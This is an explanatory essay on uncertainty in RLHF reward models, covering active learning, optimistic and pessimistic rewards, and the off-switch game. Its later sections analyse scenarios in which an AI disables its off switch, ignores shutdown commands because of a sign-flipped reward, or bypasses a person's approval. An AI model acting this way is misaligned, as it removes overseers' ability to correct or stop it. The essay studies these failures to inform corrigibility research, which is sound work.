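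Bias is harder to handle, because a richer likelihood can represent the problem without solving it. Suppose the gap in u and the gap in h between a confident answer and a hesitant one have independent N(0, 1) priors, and unlimited comparisons have established that the two gaps sum to 2. The posterior for the gap in utility then has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, whereas the ordinary model would have given a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0. The wider posterior better reflects the uncertainty about utility, and further comparisons of the same kind will never narrow it. But its mean and standard deviation depend on the priors. If the prior for the pull of a confident tone had a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior mean would be 1.98, and the model would be almost as wrong as the ordinary one if the pull is in fact strong.

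Other kinds of evidence can narrow the uncertainty, such as a few judgements from experts who had time to check the facts. These would show how far ordinary annotators' choices depart from informed ones. But using them this way means assuming that the experts' judgements are closer to what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

A larger model of annotators also needs more data per person, and it can still be wrong. Someone who assumes two groups when there are five will get a confident posterior over two reward functions that blend the five groups' preferences. The reply therefore shows that Bayesian reward models can account for any error that their designers anticipated, but not for others.

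### A test under optimisation

A direct comparison between uncertainty and error on answers produced by optimisation is missing. An experimenter could train several kinds of reward model on the same human comparisons, including an ensemble, a Laplace approximation and a sampled posterior. Each model would select the answer it scores highest from 1, 16, 256, 4,096 and 12,500 candidates, and people would compare the selected answers with ordinary answers to the same questions. When the utility gap between two answers is small, about 25 judgements of the pair estimate it to within roughly 0.4. With 500 pairs at each of the five levels, the experiment would take 62,500 judgements for each reward model, about as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains.

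The experimenter would then divide each error in the predicted gap by the standard deviation the model gave for it, after allowing for noise in the human estimates. If the uncertainty is right, these ratios should have a typical size of about 1 at every level of selection. If they grow from 1 to 5 as n rises, the model's standard deviations become too small under stronger selection, even if they were well calibrated on ordinary answers. The experimenter would also need to check whether the standard deviation predicts errors better than simple quantities do, such as the answer's length or its distance from the training data, because if length predicts them equally well, the posterior adds nothing to a length penalty.

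To separate the sources of error, some annotators should judge similar pairs twice, and experts should check a sample of the winners. If errors shrink after retraining on comparisons of selected answers, they came from gaps in the data. Those that remain and correspond to differences between annotators or to the experts' corrections came from the likelihood.

The hardest version of the test would be to search for answers with a high reward and a low uncertainty, and ask people about those. D'Angelo and Henning propose something similar for networks in general. No collection of unfamiliar examples can cover everything outside the training data, so they suggest generating inputs where the network is most certain and checking that these look like the training data. This search is also realistic for a reward model, because training a language model on the reward minus a penalty for uncertainty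 pushes it towards the same kind of answers. If people like most of the answers the search finds, there is good reason to rely on the uncertainty, but if many are nonsense, the penalty has only changed which errors the language model learns to exploit.

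## How to act on an uncertain utility function

Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent that has to act on what it already knows needs only the posterior mean of the reward. For such an agent, an action worth exactly 2 is as good as one worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, because both average 2. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this result assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward. It also assumes that the posterior is right and that the designers care only about the average. Where these assumptions fail, taking the posterior's spread into account can improve the agent's decisions.

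### What a question is worth

The usual score for a possible question is its *information gain*, the same epistemic part of the entropy that Duffield and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar text. If p_w is the probability, under weights w, that a person prefers A to B, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits, then

information gain = H(average of p_w) − average of H(p_w)

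where both averages are over the posterior. This is the amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy of the posterior, on average.

| Predictions of two equally likely models | Average prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.22 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

In the two middle rows, the models' utility gaps differ by the same amount, about 2.4, yet one question is worth seven times as much as the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise concludes from a related measure that comparisons are informative when the two options have very different features and the outcome is not close to certain.

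After the 100 original comparisons in the length-and-accuracy example, one more question of the same kind would provide about 0.007 bits of information. A question about a padded answer would provide 0.33 bits, almost fifty times as much.

However, information gain counts everything the agent could learn about the weights, including things that will never affect a decision. A comparison between two terrible answers can score highly even if no sensible system would give either of them.

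### Do chosen questions save labels?

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested information gain as a way to choose from about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using an ensemble of small networks trained on features from a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. Choosing by information gain alone did no better than choosing at random.

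Developers collect labels in batches, but the formula scores each question as if it were the only one, so a batch fills up with near-copies of the best question. If two models predict 0.9 and 0.1, asking the question once gives 0.53 bits of information, but asking a second person the same question adds only 0.21. In the experiment, only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. Melo and colleagues therefore added a term that favours prompts far from those already chosen in the language model's feature space. The combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same fit on Reddit, and 68% fewer on news articles, which the training data did not include. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

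These are good results with real human labels, but they measure how well the model predicts comparisons, not how a language model behaves after training on its rewards. The diversity term uses no preference labels. Removing either term made the results worse, so the posterior contributed but was not enough by itself.

Cercola and colleagues also use their last-layer posterior for *Thompson sampling*, which partly avoids the blind spot of information gain. The program draws one reward function from the posterior and takes the answer that scores highest under it. It then picks a second answer using a weighted mix of two scores, one favouring strong answers and the other favouring answers whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain.

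A 70-million-parameter reward model trained this way on 1,400 comparisons reached an accuracy of 0.597, against 0.561 for one trained on random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons it reached 0.635 against 0.549, but that was a single run, and the best setting gave the uncertainty score no weight. Giving that score all the weight led to 0.587. The random baseline also did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests chance had a large effect. Another reward model, not people, supplied the labels. The study is mild evidence for asking about good answers and weaker evidence for asking about uncertain ones.

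More recent results are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection while training language models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of their own answers. Active selection did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long. But it did seem to prevent some failed runs. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by almost 10 points on average under random selection, with huge variation between runs, but did not fall under active selection.

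However, Oh and colleagues tested a different rule from information gain. Their rule picks the prompts on which the language model's answers vary most, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in predicted reward. A large gap means that the reward model already predicts the choice with confidence, so information gain would avoid these pairs. Their explanation for the result is more worrying for active learning in general. They suspect that a language model's own answers are varied enough for random pairs to provide most of the information needed. That would be true only if the random pairs differ in the ways that matter to people. For example, if a model never writes long but inaccurate answers, random pairs will not show whether people dislike them.

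By contrast, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on well-chosen questions picked better answers from sets of eight, as judged by two larger reward models. It had a smaller advantage over D-optimal design, a classical rule that picks questions to shrink the volume of uncertainty about the weights. In Zhou and Biyik's control tasks, choosing questions by information gain clearly helped an ensemble but not their own method. Choosing questions seems to help most when labels are few and the candidates vary widely, and much of the benefit seems to come from diversity.

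### Why the best-looking answer disappoints

Suppose 100 answers have true utilities drawn from a standard Gaussian, and a reward model estimates each one with an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The highest estimate will average 3.5, but the true utility of that answer will average only 1.8. An answer gets the highest estimate partly because it is good and partly because its error happens to be positive, so the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. With 10,000 answers, the average overestimate grows from 1.8 to 2.7.

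Using exact posterior means removes the disappointment. Here the prior and the error have equal variance, so the posterior mean is half the estimate, and the winner's posterior mean and true utility both average 1.8. This holds in general, for any number of candidates, because the choice depends only on the data, and given the data, the expected utility of whichever answer the agent chooses is by definition that answer's posterior mean.

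Using posterior means can also change which answer wins. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 2.4, while an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 3 has a posterior mean of 1. Likewise, the reward model in the earlier example had learned nothing about the strange answers, so an exact posterior with a prior mean of 0 would have scored each of them 0. The best ordinary answers would then have won in large batches without any penalty for uncertainty.

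If the posterior is exact, subtracting a penalty for variance can only lower expected utility. There are still two reasons to do it. First, the designers may think that a very bad answer does more harm than a very good one does good, which comparisons between pairs of answers do not measure. Second, the penalty can protect against a wrong posterior. This seems to be the main reason in practice, since the posteriors of real reward models are only approximate. The penalty gives this protection only if the estimated variance is larger where the errors are, which experiments have not yet established under strong optimisation.

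### An optimistic reward and a pessimistic one

How large should the penalty be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer from the objective that RLHF already uses. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original language model, π_ref. If an answer y has a known reward r(y), the best policy is

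π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

A small β therefore lets rewards change the model a lot. Hahami and colleagues ask which single number should replace r(y) when the reward is uncertain, and give two answers.

The optimistic one treats training as inference. Imagine that each answer either succeeds or fails, and succeeds with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. If r is uncertain, the probability of success is the average of exp(r/β) over the posterior. Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior over answers, then gives the best policy for an effective reward of

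r_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)]

Because the exponential function curves upwards, high possible rewards raise the average more than low ones reduce it, so r_opt is never below the mean.

The pessimistic one imagines an adversary who replaces the posterior p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

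r_pess = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). The expression in braces then equals β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)]. Only the first part depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q*, so

r_pess = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If the reward r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the two effective rewards are μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). The table uses μ = 2, σ² = 1 and β = 0.5. Its last column shows how much more weight the answer gets than an answer with a known reward of 0, if both were equally likely at first.

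| Rule | Effective reward | Relative weight in the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 3 | 403 |
| Posterior mean | 2 | 55 |
| Pessimistic | 1 | 7 |

(In the pessimistic case, the adversary moves the mean of the reward from 2 to 0 and pays 1 for doing so.)

Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic reward as Bayes-optimal under their assumption about success, and the optimism comes entirely from that assumption. The original objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior gives the posterior mean, with no bonus for uncertainty. The bonus appears because exp(r/β) gives high rewards disproportionate weight. With β = 0.5, an even chance of a reward of 0 or 4 has an optimistic value of 3.65, compared with a mean of 2. Pessimism likewise follows from assuming an adversary, not from Bayes' rule.

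Neither assumption is right everywhere. Optimism makes sense while people are still labelling answers, since it leads the system to try answers whose rewards are uncertain and find out what people think of them. It is dangerous in a finished system that nobody will correct, because it favours the answers with the most uncertain rewards.

The pessimistic formula also connects the three rules that Coste and colleagues tested for combining an ensemble. As β grows, the adversary can afford less and less, and r_pess approaches the mean of the members' rewards. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches their minimum. If the rewards are Gaussian, it is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, with a multiplier of 1/(2β). The approximation can be poor when they are not Gaussian. Take the earlier answer that five reward models scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8:

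| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −8.64 |

In the last two rows, the variance rule gives a reward below 0, although no member scored the answer that low. The rule also ignores the direction of the disagreement. If four members gave 3.2 and one gave −4.8, the mean and variance would be the same, but the exact reward at β = 2 would be −1.72 instead of 0.44. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, because a handful of networks is too few to estimate anything beyond the variance well.

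Hahami and colleagues present 1/(2β) as a principled replacement for a multiplier that developers would otherwise have to tune, but this relies on using the same β for two different purposes. The β in the training objective limits how far the policy may move from the original model, while the adversary's β represents distrust of the posterior. The paper sets the two equal for simplicity and acknowledges that they need not be. A developer who separates them has a multiplier to tune again. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether the default works better than tuning.

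### Letting a person decide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the spread differently in their off-switch game. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

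The action from the start of this section is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, an informed person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The extra 4 is the expected harm that the person prevents. A robot built only to maximize the person's utility therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without being separately programmed to obey. An action known to be worth exactly 2 has the same mean, but waiting would add nothing.

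Waiting can be better than acting even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In this example, if the person decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which is better than acting when q is above 0.6. In general, when the two possible utilities are equal and opposite, the robot should wait if the person is more likely to be right than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

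For a Gaussian belief about U they model the person as allowing the action with probability σ(U/β), which is the Bradley–Terry formula for a choice between the action and nothing. Here β measures how erratic the person is. If the mean μ is positive, waiting turns out to be better than acting exactly when

μ − σ²/(2β) < 0

This is the pessimistic effective reward again, with the person's noise in place of the penalty coefficient. The robot should ask the person whenever a sufficiently cautious estimate of the action's value is below the value of doing nothing.

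Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, connect the argument to preference learning. In their version, the person sends the robot comparisons, such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter. The robot fits a Gaussian process to them, then decides whether to cook a new recipe in place of the person's best recipe so far. They find that when the person's choices are noisy, the robot must be uncertain about the utility for it to leave the switch alone.

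Their design also avoids a practical problem. The game requires the utility of acting relative to not acting, but a reward model trained on pairs of answers can't provide it, because comparisons between answers don't set a zero point. To estimate it, someone would have to collect comparisons between giving an answer and giving none.

### When the posterior narrows

The robot's incentive to wait shrinks quickly as it learns. The table shows the robot's gain from waiting when the person is perfectly rational and the expected utility of acting is 2.

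| Standard deviation of the utility | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.000004 |

Even a small penalty for asking outweighs the last two gains. Not asking does no harm if the posterior is right, because a robot that has correctly learned what people want rarely needs to ask.

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) object that the robot can anticipate its own learning. The essay *updated deference* argues that an uncertain agent would do better to stay on, learn everything it can from people, and then pursue what it has learned than to accept shutdown. In the example, waiting for a person who is right 95% of the time is worth 5.5. If the robot could find out for itself whether the action is good, disabling the switch and investigating before acting would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources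 of information could create an incentive to disable the switch.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about the objection between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replies that an agent could become certain of something terrible only if its prior had ruled out the truth, which a sensible prior would not do. He adds that people might also object to the agent staying on to observe them, so it has a reason to ask about that too, unless observing is sure to be harmless. He also argues that an agent whose final utility function was slightly wrong, but still delivered 99.9% of the achievable value, would do far better than people on their own. Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. It then maximises its posterior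 mean utility, which he expects to be far from human values for any learning rule that anyone can now write down.

The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Russell depends on whether the agent's model of people can be wrong in a way that no evidence corrects. Current reward models can be, as the earlier examples of annotators with opposite tastes and of invented citations showed. This supports Yudkowsky's account of how errors persist but does not show that they would be catastrophic. Russell's figure of 99.9% assumes that the error has small consequences, but over-optimisation shows that a reward can be accurate on typical answers and still lead to bad ones.

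### When the posterior is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small chance of error in the reward function can break the argument that an uncertain agent will accept being shut down. In its example game, an agent has the correct reward function with probability 0.9 and one with a sign error with probability 0.1. A parameter that only the person knows makes one of the agent's actions either slightly good, at +2, or very bad, at −50. With the sign error, the bad case looks like +54 to the agent, so it takes the action even if the person tells it to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average reward by 2.5, which is more than the agent can ever gain in the game. The agent is still uncertain about the parameter, but no value of the parameter would make stopping look better.

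A wrong model of how people act can have the same effect, even when the set of possible goals is right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building task in which a robot is unsure which of two shapes a person wants. The next block has to go at the side for the shape the person wants, while the side and the top are equally good for the other shape. If the robot assumes that people simply do what advances their goal, it treats a block at the side as only twice as likely under the right shape as under the wrong one. A prior probability b for the right shape therefore rises to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the result stays below one half, and nothing the person can do in that step will stop the robot from finishing the wrong shape.

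They fix this by changing the likelihood. The robot assumes that the person chooses actions partly to send a message, so it can infer the intended shape at once from a block at the side, because that would be an odd way to ask for the other shape. They prove that this gives the best joint strategy in a class of games where each goal can have its own signal. The proof still requires the true goal to be among those the robot considers.

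The person may also know less than the robot about the situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is written for the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the person knows which version is running.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
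|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new version, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though both share the same goal and the person is perfectly rational. Giving the person more information can even make the assistant defer less. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it will learn people's actual preferences.

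One possible response is to make the agent more uncertain than the data justify. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation and found that it strengthened the incentive to wait but made the agent less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The agent was most valuable when its variance matched that of the true posterior. Extra variance would not help in Carey's game, because the sign error affects every possibility the agent considers.

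Carey's alternative is a shutdown command that works whatever the agent believes. With the command hard-coded, the person in his game can tell the agent to take a safe action worth 1 and then to shut down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent will avoid the states in which the command works if it can. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown leads to other failures, such as shutting down when it should be working. Carey leaves that problem unsolved, but argues that shutdown should depend on something much easier to check than an entire prior and reward function, such as one small verified module.
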